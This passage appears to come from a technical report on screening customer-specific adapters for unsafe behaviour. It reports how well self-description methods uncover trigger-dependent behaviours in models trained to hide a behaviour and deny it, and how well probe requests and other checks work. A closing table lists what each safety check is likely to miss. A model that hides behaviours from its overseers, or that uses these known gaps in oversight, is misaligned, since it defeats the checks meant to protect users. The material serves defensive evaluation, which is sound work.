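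A judge rated how well the answers for the other 100 adapters matched the true topics on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average score was 4.76. When the model was asked directly, without the second adapter, its answers scored 1.21. A separate model that guessed the topic from 20 ordinary questions and answers scored 1.38, which shows how easily a short test can miss behaviour that depends on a trigger.

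The method also worked with an unfamiliar kind of trigger. It scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of the message and 4.58 when the character was at a random position. However, a version trained to report the trigger itself got none of 100 right. The method also didn't carry over to a different kind of learned content. On adapters trained on news stories, the topic version scored 1.25, while a version trained for that purpose scored 4.22.

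Shenoy and colleagues used a larger model and much more varied training behaviours. They tested their adapter on 56 models trained to hide a worrying behaviour and deny having it. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the adapter and 53 per cent with the next-best tool. The adapter's main weakness is that models with none of the training behaviours often report having one.

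The company is more concerned with accidental changes in safety, which Yoshida and colleagues studied using public adapters. Each model had to report whether it had become safer, riskier or neither for a given category of harm. The table gives the accuracy of their own method, followed in brackets by the accuracy of always giving the most common training answer.

| Test case | Qwen3-14B (%) | Gemma3-12B (%) |
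|---|---|---|
| New adapters, familiar categories | 72.6 (64.6) | 60.6 (53.7) |
| Familiar adapters, new categories | 66.9 (43.7) | 61.2 (45.0) |
| New adapters, new categories | 56.3 (48.4) | 51.9 (51.0) |

The company generates a new adapter for each new customer, so the first and last rows matter most to it. The gains in those rows are 1 to 8 points, too small to base a release decision on.

Generated adapters could be even harder to describe. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) found that self-description gets less reliable when the adapters differ from those in training, for example in learning rate. To counter this, it also trains on averages of existing adapters, which adds variety without more fine-tuning. This raised the rate of correct descriptions by 4.7 percentage points on the 56 models with hidden behaviours. A company with a generator could produce thousands of real training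 adapters almost as easily, but it would still have to measure how each one behaves.

### Probe requests and a fallback

The most direct check is to send each new adapter a short set of harmful requests. If any answer is harmful, the company falls back to the base model without the adapter.

Suppose 500 of the 50,000 customers' models answer 5 per cent of harmful requests harmfully, and the rest answer 0.1 per cent harmfully. With 20 random requests per model, the check catches about 320 of the 500 and misses 180. It also rejects about 980 of the safer models because of a single harmful answer. About 1,300 customers therefore get the fallback, and the team has to generate and judge a million answers. The team could retest the rejected models with more requests to recover most of the 980.

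Probe requests are impractical when the system writes a new adapter for every prompt, since each check would take many times more compute than the answer. A filter that runs on every request, such as HyperSafe, could catch some of the harmful requests that the probes don't cover.

The table compares the checks. Its last column covers only the studies named in this section and the earlier tests of generated adapters.

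| Check | Cost per adapter | Likely misses | Tested on generated adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and minimum size, Aharon and colleagues | Almost none | Harmful adapters made for the right base model | No |
| Maximum size | Almost none | Small updates that disrupt refusal | Reduced strength in *LatentSkill*, for task success only |
| Direction, *CSULoRA* | Matrix calculations, no model calls | Harm in the directions it keeps | No |
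| Spectra, Paul | Matrix calculations, no model calls | Adapters made by an unfamiliar method | No |
| Self-description, Shenoy and colleagues | A few answers, after expensive training | Unfamiliar behaviours, with many false alarms | No |
| Probe requests | 20 answers and 20 judgments in the example | Rare failures and kinds of request left out | Harmful requests in Compliance2LoRA's evaluation, but not as a release check |
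| Fallback to the base model | Loss of the customisation, or slower answers | Every failure the other checks miss | No |

The fallback gives the customer a model with no information about the business. Putting the page in the prompt would fix that, but the page may weaken refusals there too, so the team should first rerun the same 20 requests with the page in the prompt.
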